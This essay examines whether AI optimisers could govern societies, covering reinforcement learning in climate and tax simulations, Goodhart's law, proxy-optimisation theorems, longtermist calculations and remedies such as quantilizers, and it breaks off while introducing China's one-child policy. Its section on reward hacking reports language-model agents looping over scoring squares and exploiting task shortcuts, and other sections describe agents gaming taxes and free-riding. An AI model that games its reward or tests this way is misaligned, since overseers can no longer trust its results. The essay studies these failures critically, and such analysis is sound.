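The World3 team chose its policies by hand. Reinforcement learning automates the search. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) was among the first studies to try it on a model of the Earth and its economy. The learning program, or *agent*, acts as a single government for the whole world.

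The *state* is everything the agent can observe. In the simpler of their two models, it consists of three numbers: the excess carbon in the atmosphere (A), the world's yearly economic output (Y) and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy (S). Three equations move them forward:

- yearly change in A = emissions − A/50
- yearly change in Y = (0.03 − 0.0000857 × A) × Y
- yearly change in S = renewable energy produced − S/50

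In the model, the economy would grow by 3% a year with no excess carbon. Excess carbon slows that growth, which stops when the excess reaches 350 billion tonnes. Output requires energy, which comes from fossil fuels or renewables. The more the world knows about renewables, the cheaper they get and the less carbon it emits.

Every year the agent picks an *action*. It can do nothing, halve the basic growth rate to 1.5%, support renewables through taxes and subsidies, or do both of the last two. It has to keep carbon below 345 billion tonnes and output above $40 trillion a year. The simplest *reward*, which Strnad and colleagues call the survival reward, is one point for each year inside both limits and nothing otherwise.

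Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent picks an action, at first at random.
2. The simulation calculates the state a year later and gives the reward.
3. The agent updates its estimate of how much total reward that action leads to from that state.
4. The cycle continues until the world crosses a limit, settles down or runs out of time. Then the simulation starts again from slightly different conditions.

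Over as many as 10,000 simulated histories, the agent makes fewer choices at random and bases more of them on its estimates. A neural network stores these estimates because no table could list every combination of carbon, output and knowledge. Training takes an hour or two on an ordinary laptop.

The total also depends on a *discount factor*, which shrinks rewards that come later. Strnad and colleagues set it at 0.96, so each year counts for 4% less than the year before. Staying inside the limits forever is then worth 25 points, while staying inside them for 30 years and then crossing one is worth 17.7. A safe year a century from now counts for less than 2% of a safe year today. They tuned the discount factor only to help the agent learn, but a real government using one would also be deciding how much people owe their descendants.

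### What the survival reward produced

The agent found safe routes that an earlier mathematical method had ruled out. At first it both slowed growth and supported renewables, and later it only supported renewables.

In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024), the agent couldn't keep braking economic growth because output would fall too far. The model starts with 240 billion tonnes of carbon and $70 trillion of output. At that level of carbon, the economy grows by about 0.9% a year without the brake and shrinks by about 0.6% a year with it. Holding the brake too long pushes output towards the $40 trillion limit, but releasing it before renewables are cheap enough lets the world drift back to fossil fuels.

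Some of the agents trained on the survival reward ended up in that second world. They stayed close to the limits, with no knowledge of renewables left, and had to keep intervening to avoid crossing them. No available policy led back to the green future. These agents had still done their task, because a year in the fossil-fuelled world earned one point, the same as a year in the green one. When Strnad and colleagues rewarded distance from the limits instead, the trained agents always reached the green future.

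This small computer model applies the barest definition of survival. An objective function that measures only whether people are still inside the limits scores a flourishing society and a precarious one the same, and in this model the difference between the two was permanent.

The agent also did well in a second model with seven variables, but training was harder. At one stage it learned to do nothing between years 20 and 60, which seemed harmless until carbon crossed the limit more than a century into the run. It corrected this only after many more attempts. With further training its performance declined again, perhaps because its memory had filled with late, easy years and lost the crucial early ones. Random errors in what the agent observed could also greatly reduce its performance. Real governments routinely work with such errors and don't get thousands of attempts.

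### Countries that disagree

Rudd-Jones and colleagues avoided the large assumption of a single world government by splitting the same model among several agents, each with its own economy but all sharing one atmosphere. The agents reached the green future in over 90% of tests when they had the same goal, but rarely when some had opposing goals.

This result doesn't show that a single world authority could get countries to agree, though supporters of one could cite it. The researchers created agreement by giving every agent the same reward, and no world ruler could do that with countries such as Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

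Newer work keeps the countries separate and changes the rules between them. The best-known example is *RICE-N*, a model of regions that trade and negotiate over climate policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a climate club that charges tariffs on outsiders can sustain itself in the versions tested, and the same economy can produce quite different results under different negotiating rules.

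Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, tested how harshly an agreement should punish countries that break it. Each year from 2016 to 2085, four identical simulated countries choose how much to spend on cutting emissions and on protecting themselves from damage. Before acting, each country can offer the others deals on methane cuts and accept or reject the deals it is offered. Each country's score is the negative of its climate damage and policy costs, so a score closer to zero is better.

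An agent in this world benefits from free-riding. If all four agents make equal efforts, each scores −21.78. If one does less, its score improves to −21.69 and the others' scores fall to −21.87. The table shows what the agents learned to do under different penalties, with three training runs for each penalty.

| Penalty | Combined score | Peak warming (°C) | Highest average commitment accepted (0 to 1) |
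|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56 | Not reported |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0.32 |

Agreements without penalties left the countries worse off than equal effort would have, with a combined score of −87.1. A low penalty raised the combined score above the equal-effort level, although countries still broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. Under the medium penalty, they broke none. The high penalty deterred countries from making ambitious promises and made the combined score worse in some runs, though warming stayed about as low.

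Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Its biggest simplification is that the countries are identical, whereas real negotiations are largely about who is rich, who is vulnerable and who caused the problem. The simulation also imposes every penalty automatically, without error or cost. Still, the result is modest evidence against the idea that more top-down force always brings more cooperation.

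### Taxes and votes

Climate models treat a country as one decision-maker. Other experiments have put individuals under an algorithm's rules.

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce simulated workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some earn far more from building than others. A learning program called the planner sets income tax rates for seven brackets at the start of each tax year and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn how to earn the most under these taxes, while the planner learns which taxes give the highest score, defined as equality multiplied by productivity.

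The planner beat a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by 16% on that score. The simulated workers also learned, and some began alternating between high-income and low-income years to reduce their taxes. When the researchers tried an AI-designed tax on human players in a simplified version of the game, it did about as well as the Saez formula on equality and productivity, though it did more for the poorest.

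The score is also debatable. It multiplies equality by productivity, so an economy that loses half its equality keeps the same score if its output doubles. Many voters would think this gives equality too little weight, and many others too much.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried to avoid choosing such a score. Players in groups of four received unequal sums, with one getting ten coins a round and the others sometimes as few as two. Each decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained virtual players to imitate human ones, then used them to train an algorithm that was rewarded for winning votes. New human players then tried the algorithm's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to keep.

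The algorithm's rule won majorities against three human-designed alternatives: equal shares for all, returns in proportion to the number of coins each player contributed, and returns in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player contributed. The algorithm's rule took account of how much each player could afford to give, so poor players who gave generously did well. It paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of what they had, even if they were rich.

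Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to a machine making rules that people endorse. But maximising votes is still a choice of objective, and it allows a majority to get its way at a minority's expense every time. Koster and colleagues recognised that danger and said they were not proposing government by AI. The players could also compare both rules within an hour and leave with their winnings, whereas nobody can try two climate policies for a century each before voting on them.

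In a later study from the same line of work, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues trained an algorithm to distribute a shared resource to people who could return some of it with interest or keep it all. The algorithm sustained the resource by giving generously when it was plentiful and temporarily giving less to people who kept everything. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to players, who preferred it to the algorithm.

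### Language models with a lake to share

GovSim replaces the people with language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues gave five AI agents a lake holding 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. If each takes 12, only 40 remain, which become 80. Taking 12 each again leaves 20, which become 40, too few for everyone to take 12 in the third month.

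Of the 15 models tested, only the most capable sustained the lake's fish stock for the full 12 months, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Discussion among the agents helped a great deal, as did asking them to consider what would happen if everybody fished the way they themselves planned to.

Those models are several generations old, so the 54% is weak evidence of what current ones would do. But later experiments suggest that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring cooperation, since carefully working out what is best for oneself can lead to free-riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, put language models in a game where each could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish or reward others. Some ordinary models cooperated reliably, while OpenAI's o1 models, which were built to reason at length before answering, cooperated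 much less.

Simulated societies have also grown. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues gave as many as 100 language-model workers backgrounds based on US census data and had another language model set their taxes. These taxes improved total welfare over the Saez solution, and letting the workers vote periodically on who should set them improved it further. The workers are more varied than the wood-gatherers in the 2020 simulation, but a model playing a nurse from Ohio still produces text about how such a nurse might respond to a tax, and nobody yet knows how often a real nurse would respond that way.

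### From simulation to government

In each of these systems, a person first chose the reward. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, say that the modeller makes this choice and that it can be arbitrary. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, say that no established science shows which goal a society should optimise. They also report doubts about whether anyone should optimise a society for a single goal.

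Careful design can reduce the problem. In *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025) model economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a safe zone where people have enough but don't exceed the planet's limits. About 91% of the policy combinations in their toy model fall outside that zone. A combination's score is negative if it misses either the social or the environmental target, however well it does on the other. But inside the zone the score adds the two together, so a large social surplus can make up for a thin environmental margin. Vrizzi and O'Neill admit this doesn't quite fit the Doughnut, which is supposed to rule out such trades.

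Another option is to protect people through constraints. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a search by Kübler and colleagues that accepts a climate policy only if no age group is worse off than under business as usual. This prevents the optimiser from making today's pensioners worse off to benefit future generations. The constraint also treats business as usual as the fair starting point, which a young person facing decades of warming might dispute.

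Even when the goal is fixed, a technical detail in a model can change the policy it recommends. DICE, an influential model of the climate and the economy, calculates an "optimal" carbon tax. The review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), citing work by Cai, Judd and Lontzek, reports that this tax is up to roughly 50% higher when the model moves forward in steps of ten years instead of one.

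Rudd-Jones and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 paper that any learned policy is only as valid as its simulator. A stronger optimiser doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because it is better at finding policies that work only because of a mistake in the model. The team sees more promise in using simulations to map dangerous paths, because researchers can be more confident that a policy leads to disaster than that it is the best one available. Such mapping is a good use for an adviser, but it gives little support to machine rule, which needs one policy to impose.

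People's reactions are harder still to simulate. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a government can't safely predict the effects of a new policy from past behaviour, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The AI Economist partly addresses this problem, since its simulated workers adapt to each new tax, but only in ways the simulation allows. They can shift their income between years, for example, but can't emigrate, strike, bribe an official or riot.

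### Whether machines foresee better

A defender of machine rule might still argue that an AI would predict the future better than any minister, and in some fields AI already does. In 2024 Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GenCast, a weather model trained on four decades of weather records. It forecasts up to 15 days ahead and beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures the team compared.

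Political and economic events are harder to predict, but machines have been catching up there too. In ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, language models and people give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. Their forecasts are graded with the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that the models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028. Relying on people to stay ahead at this kind of forecasting is therefore a considerable risk.

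But most of those questions resolve within months. Optimising for survival requires forecasts over decades or centuries, and a forecaster who gets no results for 50 years has little chance to improve. Governing also requires predictions about policies that nobody adopts. If a machine bans a technology because it predicts a catastrophe, and no catastrophe follows, the ban may have prevented one or achieved nothing. No forecaster can build a track record of predicting human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would survive to check the forecast.

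## What happens when a society is optimised for one target

An AI system that forecast perfectly would still govern badly if it had the wrong target. Suppose a government wants to prevent engineered pandemics, so it tells the system to minimise the number of registered laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. Some laboratories would continue this work but stop registering. The number would fall while the danger stayed the same or grew, because inspectors would no longer know where to look. This proxy misses part of the goal because it doesn't count unregistered laboratories.

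Better measurement might make the proxy accurate, but the goal would still omit other things that people value. A system that tracked the true risk of a pandemic could still close most of the world's biology departments, because its formula gives no weight to new medicines or the freedom to do research.

The designers could then add medicine and freedom to the formula but rank preventing pandemics above any amount of either. The system would give up any amount of medicine or freedom for even the smallest reduction in pandemic risk. Neither better data nor a longer list of goals would help, because the formula already contains the right items but gives one of them unlimited weight.

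### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments rely on them for control. The most familiar reason is that people respond to the target. In the early 2000s, the government told English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait in ambulances queued outside, because the clock started only when they came through the door. The simulated workers in Salesforce's tax experiment did something similar when they alternated between high-income and low-income years.

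A proxy can also fail when nobody games it, because it may track the goal only under ordinary conditions. A country that stores a year's supply of grain is safer from famine than one that stores a month's supply, but trying to store 20 years' supply will leave people hungry today. Optimisation leads to such extremes because they score highest, and people have the least experience of whether the proxy still works under those conditions.

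### Safety and freedom

Mathematically, a bad proxy and an incomplete goal do harm in the same way. In both cases, the score includes only some of the things people care about.

Suppose a society has ten units of effort to split between safety, *s*, and freedom, *f*. The true value of a split is:

value = ln *s* + ln *f*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Using it assumes that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before and that having none at all is a disaster. The society's ruler is an optimiser whose objective function counts only *s*.

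| Safety (the score) | Freedom | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

Up to *s* = 5, the target works well. A society that started at *s* = 1 might see safety and general well-being rise together for years, and its citizens would have good evidence for trusting the ruler. Beyond *s* = 5, the two no longer rise together, but the score keeps rising as before, so the ruler has no reason to stop. As *s* approaches 10, the true value falls without limit.

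A constraint that *f* must be at least 1 stops the fall at 2.20. The optimiser settles at *f* = 1 because every split with more freedom scores lower. The constraint prevents a disaster but leaves the society no better off than it was at *s* = 1.

### Why omitted values fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model an AI system changes a world that has many features people value. The conditions are:

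1. People want more of every feature, and the proxy rises with each feature it counts.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.
3. The proxy omits at least one feature.
4. The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If the world settles into a stable state under these conditions, every omitted feature will be at its minimum. Suppose one of them, such as freedom, were still above its minimum. The system could then reduce freedom slightly, use the resources this released to increase safety, and raise its score, so it had not yet reached the highest score.

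This need not be terrible, because the minimum might be tolerable. The stronger result, that true value eventually falls below any given level, requires two more conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, a property that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express mathematically as *compactness*. Second, the minimum of an omitted feature must be low enough. The safety example meets the second condition because the logarithm has no lower limit as freedom approaches zero.

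The paper's example is a social media feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but count only the first two because the others are hard to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops. In the paper's simulation, the same thing happened whichever two features the designers counted.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that omitted features fall to their minimum but thinks the stronger result depends too much on how low that minimum is. In his example, a society cares equally about happiness and beauty, but its ruler maximises only happiness. With limited resources, the society ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If it started with two units of each, its total has risen from 4 to about 4.25, so maximising happiness alone has helped. If it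 started with three of each, its total has fallen from 6 to about 4.25.

He therefore proposes a different condition, which he calls *Actual Balance*. It holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today and matters so much that any world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy for long enough then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Freedom very plausibly meets this condition in a reasonably free country. In a country close to collapse, though, a ruler who pursued only safety might well improve matters for a while. We can't tell from either result how long that improvement would last, because both describe only where the process ends.

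*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI system can copy human values almost perfectly and still choose a disaster. For example, a system might control two railway switches, which have four possible arrangements. People rate them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one in which two trains crash, 0. The system agrees on the first three but rates the crash 1.0, so it chooses the crash. If people regard no outcome as perfect, any amount of error makes such a disaster possible, though not certain. If the system's only mistake were to underrate the 0.4 arrangement, it would still choose the best one. But an optimiser searches for the highest rating, so it will find any bad outcome that its designers have mistakenly rated highest. With ten switches, designers would have 1,024 arrangements to check for such mistakes.

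Survival is also a weak target because much of its value lies in what it makes possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines an agent that can move from a useful intermediate stage to a very valuable final goal. If the proxy gives the intermediate stage even a twentieth of the final goal's reward, the agent scores highest by staying there. Similarly, a government that scored preparedness for its own sake could keep its people in shelters, always preparing and never living the lives that the preparation was meant to protect.

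### Whether AI systems really pursue the score

These results are about idealised optimisers, so it matters whether existing AI systems behave at all like them. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models small grid puzzles, some of which had a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers intended. In a puzzle with a hazardous shortcut, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. In a boat race, it stepped back and forth over one scoring square instead of going round the course. Training smaller models by reinforcement learning raised the visible reward without improving the hidden score.

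Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model were exceptions. One completed the laps, and the other had identical visible and hidden scores in a puzzle about watering tomatoes. The researchers didn't tell the models the purpose of each puzzle, so some of the bad results may reflect confusion. When they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, though the best model reached 48 without that instruction.

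More realistic tasks produced lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long computer tasks that offered shortcuts. Depending on the model, the shortcuts were exploited in 0% to 13.9% of attempts. Of two models built on the same base, the one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning had a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for the other. Making the tests harder to exploit cut the rate by 87.7%.

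Reward hacking therefore does happen, but it isn't inevitable, and designers can do a lot to reduce it. In a test, they can close a loophole before the next attempt, an advantage a government wouldn't have. Tax law suggests that societies close loopholes slowly, even when only humans are looking for them.

### When survival always comes first

Now suppose the designers have measured everything correctly and left nothing out, but survival always comes first. Philosophers call this *lexical priority*, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

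If a ruler gives humanity's survival lexical priority, even the smallest gain in the odds of survival outweighs any other loss. In an invented example, one policy gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years, and people live well. A second policy raises the chance to 90.0000001%, but everybody lives in a labour camp. The ruler has to choose the second policy.

Other values would count only if two policies had exactly the same survival odds. This would almost never happen with real forecasts, since the odds for any two policies would differ at some decimal place. Freedom would therefore have almost no effect on any decision, even though it was part of the formula.

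The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that one principle can take strict priority over others only if people can satisfy it and then move on to the next. He gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains. A country can establish equal voting rights and then turn to other goals. But it can always improve its odds of survival further, for example by tracking another asteroid or closing another laboratory, so if survival came first, the country would never get to its other goals.

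### A hundred billion possible lives

Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, but few defend giving survival lexical priority over other goods. They more often rely on *expected value*, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Other goods can then outweigh survival in principle, but whether they ever would depends on how many future people the calculation includes.

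Bostrom suggested a figure in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for about 10^16 lives of a century each. A policy that raises the probability of survival by 0.00001, or one in 100,000, then counts as:

0.00001 × 10^16 = 10^11 lives

Raising the odds of long-term survival by one in 100,000 is therefore worth 100 billion expected lives, more than 12 times the number of people alive today. An optimiser that used this calculation would accept a policy that killed half the world's population, provided the survivors could rebuild and the policy still raised the odds by that much overall. Expected value gives survival a finite weight, but one so large that it is unlimited in practice.

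One objection is that such reasoning is *fanatical*, meaning that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit overrides any certain good. But fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks. Most people would trade the certainty of saving a million lives for a 99% chance of saving a billion. Suppose they keep making such trades, each time accepting a 1% smaller chance of saving a thousand times as many lives. After 1,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 23,000, and consistency requires them to prefer that gamble to saving the million for certain. To refuse, they have to say either that at some step no number of lives makes up for a slightly smaller chance, or that their preferences don't form a consistent order.

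Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept such gambles. Cross and colleagues cite Hayden Wilkinson's 2022 argument that a coherent value system has to accept them, and Bottomley and Williamson's direct rebuttal from 2025. One way to avoid the gambles is to cap the value of any outcome, so that further lives eventually add almost nothing. But anyone who accepts a cap must also accept that saving another billion people hardly matters once enough others exist.

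The probability may deserve more suspicion than the ethics. Nobody can measure a change of one in 100,000 in the odds of human survival. A worldwide surveillance system might stop a terrorist with a virus, or it might help a tyrant who later starts a nuclear war. An honest analyst might put its effect anywhere between −0.0001 and +0.00012. The midpoint is 0.00001, but multiplying the range by 10^16 gives anything from a trillion lives lost to 1.2 trillion saved. An optimiser would make this worse by picking policies whose effects it had overestimated, as it does with errors in a simulator.

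The figure of 10^16 also assumes that a species that survives this danger will survive later ones. David Thorstad doubts this, and dropping the assumption greatly lowers the figure. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% a century, humanity can expect about 100 more centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is 10^11 future lives, and the same policy now counts as a million lives. That is still a great deal, but a government could no longer use it to justify killing billions.

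A third objection concerns rights. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described rights as *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal rather than quantities to maximise. On this view the labour camps are wrong however large the calculated benefit. Nozick left open whether rights still hold when violating them would avert a moral catastrophe, which is the case a survival objective would raise most often.

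Longtermists have good replies to some of this. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. If he is roughly right, sensible policies could reduce it by much more than one in 100,000, and defending them doesn't require tiny probabilities. People also act on small chances without being called fanatics, as when they wear a seat belt on a short drive. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the citizens alive now, already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

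On rights, William MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations which justify harming people for the sake of good consequences are almost never right in practice. A person can believe this and still care strongly about the future, but a machine that maximised survival would show the same restraint only if its designers wrote it into the objective function. These replies support larger budgets for pandemic prevention and better advisers, but they are a much weaker defence of a ruler that maximises one number.

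### Many values and many people

Isaiah Berlin would have objected to reducing a society's goals to one number. He thought liberty, equality, mercy and justice were all real goods that often conflict, and that no common scale can settle every such conflict. Even a good choice between them can therefore mean a real loss, and different societies may reasonably choose differently. He warned that people who believe in a final solution to human problems will think any sacrifice justified to reach it. A survival target invites the same reasoning, because a ruler can claim that any suffering today is necessary to protect all future human life.

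Rawls also objected that utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total welfare, ignores the separateness of persons. It weighs losses against gains across a whole society in the way one person weighs them within her own life. A woman may sensibly accept pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because she gets the benefit. But a farmer who loses his land to a survival policy is not compensated when somebody in the year 2500 has a better life. Rawls still held that each generation must save fairly for the next, but that duty is limited, and a generation can fulfil it.

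The strongest reply is that governments already trade such goods against each other, whether or not philosophers think they can be measured on a common scale. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million when it judged safety projects. A council that leaves a dangerous junction alone because repairs are too expensive also limits what it will spend to save a life, but nobody has written the limit down. An objective function at least makes the trade-off visible. Citizens could object if they read that it assigned a life a value of $2 million, but they may never find out what value the council's neglect implies.

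This is a good argument for publishing the weights and for using AI systems to show officials what their decisions imply, but a weaker one for having a single target. Governments make trade-offs in many places, with different weights, and they reverse some of them after an election or a lawsuit. The inconsistency is wasteful, but it keeps one wrong weight from determining every decision.

### What planners can't see

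James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about governments that simplified what they ruled. It opens with German foresters of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who wanted a steady yield of timber. They replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, mostly Norway spruce, and cleared away the undergrowth. The first generation of trees grew very well. The second grew much worse because it lacked the old forest's soil life and variety, which the foresters had not recorded.

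Scott called the aim of such schemes *legibility*. Officials make people and land easier to count, tax and control by forcing them into standard categories. In doing so, they lose local, practical knowledge, such as a farmer's sense of which field floods in spring. Scott thought the worst disasters, such as the Soviet collectivisation of farms, happened only when this simplification was combined with planners who had great confidence in science, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. Few goals are more legible than a single figure for the ideal population, like the one Chinese officials used to defend birth limits.

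An AI system might seem to answer Scott's objection, since it can take in far more detail than any nineteenth-century office. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, partly agree. They call the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism". Its categories can be much narrower than a bureaucracy's, they adjust to new behaviour, and they capture some of the unspoken knowledge that older categories left out.

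But people find it harder to object to categories they can't see. Farrell and Fourcade give the example of American lenders, who once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black. Anyone could see that discrimination on a map. Individual credit scores replaced this practice, and some lenders now use signals as remote as how charged customers keep their phones. Inequalities between groups can persist under such scores, but the people affected may not know which group they are in, or that there is a group at all. Officials and citizens used to argue over categories, and officials sometimes changed them. A machine-learning system makes much of this adjustment automatically, using data about what people do rather than what they say.

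Local knowledge has limits too. No villager could have discovered the hole in the ozone layer by watching the sky, so central measurement is indispensable for that kind of danger. The argument against a single target concerns what a measurement leaves out when people use it to decide everything else.

### Testing the remedies

Adding objectives can help, but a ruler may still sacrifice any value left out. In the safety example, a ruler who maximises ln *s* + ln *f* chooses five units of each, which is the best possible split. If people also value family life, and the true value is the sum of three logarithms, a ruler who counts only safety and freedom pushes family life to zero, and the true value again falls without limit. Neth similarly thinks that replacing GDP with a set of indicators can help but will still miss whatever nobody can measure.

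Constraints are better suited to unlimited weight, because no gain in the score can outweigh them. How well they work depends greatly on where designers set them. Requiring *f* to be at least 1 gives a true value of 2.20, while requiring at least 4 gives 3.18, close to the best possible 3.22. But choosing 4 over 1 requires knowing roughly what the right balance is, and people used a proxy because they lacked that knowledge. Constraints also rely on proxies. If the law guarantees an election every four years, an optimiser could hold every election on schedule and keep anything important off the ballot.

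Designers could also forbid the system to change anything its formula omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under this rule, any rise in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example, a society with one unit in safety, one in freedom and eight idle could move the idle units into safety and raise its true value from 0 to 2.20. A society that had already put nine units into freedom could not move any of them to safety, although it would gain by moving four. The rule blocks good trades along with bad ones, and the system must be able to recognise effects on things nobody has listed.

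Stopping at "good enough" attacks the pressure and leaves the target alone. Simply telling the ruler to reach *s* = 5 is not sufficient, since 9.99 also satisfies "at least 5". Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from a top fraction of the available options and doesn't insist on the very best. If every split between safety and freedom is equally available, the results are:

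| How the ruler chooses | Average true value |
|---|---|
| At random from all splits | 2.61 |
| At random from the safest three quarters | 2.78 |
| At random from the safest tenth | 1.25 |
| At random from the safest hundredth | About −1 |
| The very safest | Falls without limit |

Optimising a society a little for one target is better than not optimising it at all, but optimising it heavily is much worse than either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI systems that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, systems that behave randomly or simply are safe, very capable ones tend to cause catastrophe, and those with the right limit on their capability produce valuable results. In the paper's example of a power grid, a system that did nothing would leave the grid as it was, and one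 that acted at random would probably cause only minor disruptions, because causing serious harm takes skill.

Moderate optimisation suits problems that build up slowly, such as emissions, but it is poorly suited to the danger that Bostrom and Goertzel fear most, a single undetected person who could destroy civilisation. The case for the most powerful machine rulers therefore depends on the situations where moderate optimisation is least adequate.

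The last remedy is to make the system uncertain about its goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that a machine that doesn't know exactly what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. Uncertainty helps even if the machine never asks. If the ruler in the example is 90% sure that only safety matters and gives the true formula a 10% chance, it will choose about 9.1 units of safety and 0.9 of freedom, for a true value of 2.11. If it gives the true formula a 50% chance, it will choose about 6.7 and 3.3, for a true value of 3.10.

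Uncertainty about values helps only if an algorithmic ruler considers the right possibility. If it gives no chance that freedom matters, uncertainty about other things won't protect freedom. Uncertainty can also bring back fanaticism. If the ruler has only 1% confidence in a theory that counts 10^16 future lives, multiplying the two still gives 10^14 lives, which outweighs every theory with smaller numbers. Some philosophers suggest giving each theory votes, as in a parliament, so that none can win just because its stakes are higher.

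Uncertainty is most useful for keeping people involved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can get steady improvements from an incomplete proxy if they keep replacing it with one that counts what matters most at the time. This requires a system that does not waste resources and that changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth suggests a simpler version for public policy, stopping whenever things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. He admits that people may not notice in time, or may blame the wrong cause. His rule would not have stopped the German foresters for decades, because their first crop of trees was a success. Stopping also requires that somebody still has the power to change the target.

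## China's birth limits and the calculation behind them

In September 1980, China's leaders published an open letter urging Communist Party members to have only one child. The state held most urban couples to that limit until 2015, though its leaders could have dropped it at any time. The limit's defenders relied partly on engineers who had calculated a target population for about 2080 and how few children each woman could have if China was to reach it.

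### A missile scientist discovers population control

The leading engineer was Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union. According to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), he specialised in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and his patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser.

In the spring of 1975, Song visited a technical university in the Dutch town of Enschede with a Chinese delegation that had arrived unannounced. The professor who would normally have received him was away, so a young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, looked after him. Olsder tells the story to Waning in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*. When the two men ran out of things to say, they went for a beer at the campus bar, where Olsder brought up his group's work on population. Song was immediately interested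 in the group's problem, which was how to correct the mix of ages on an imaginary island that nobody entered or left.

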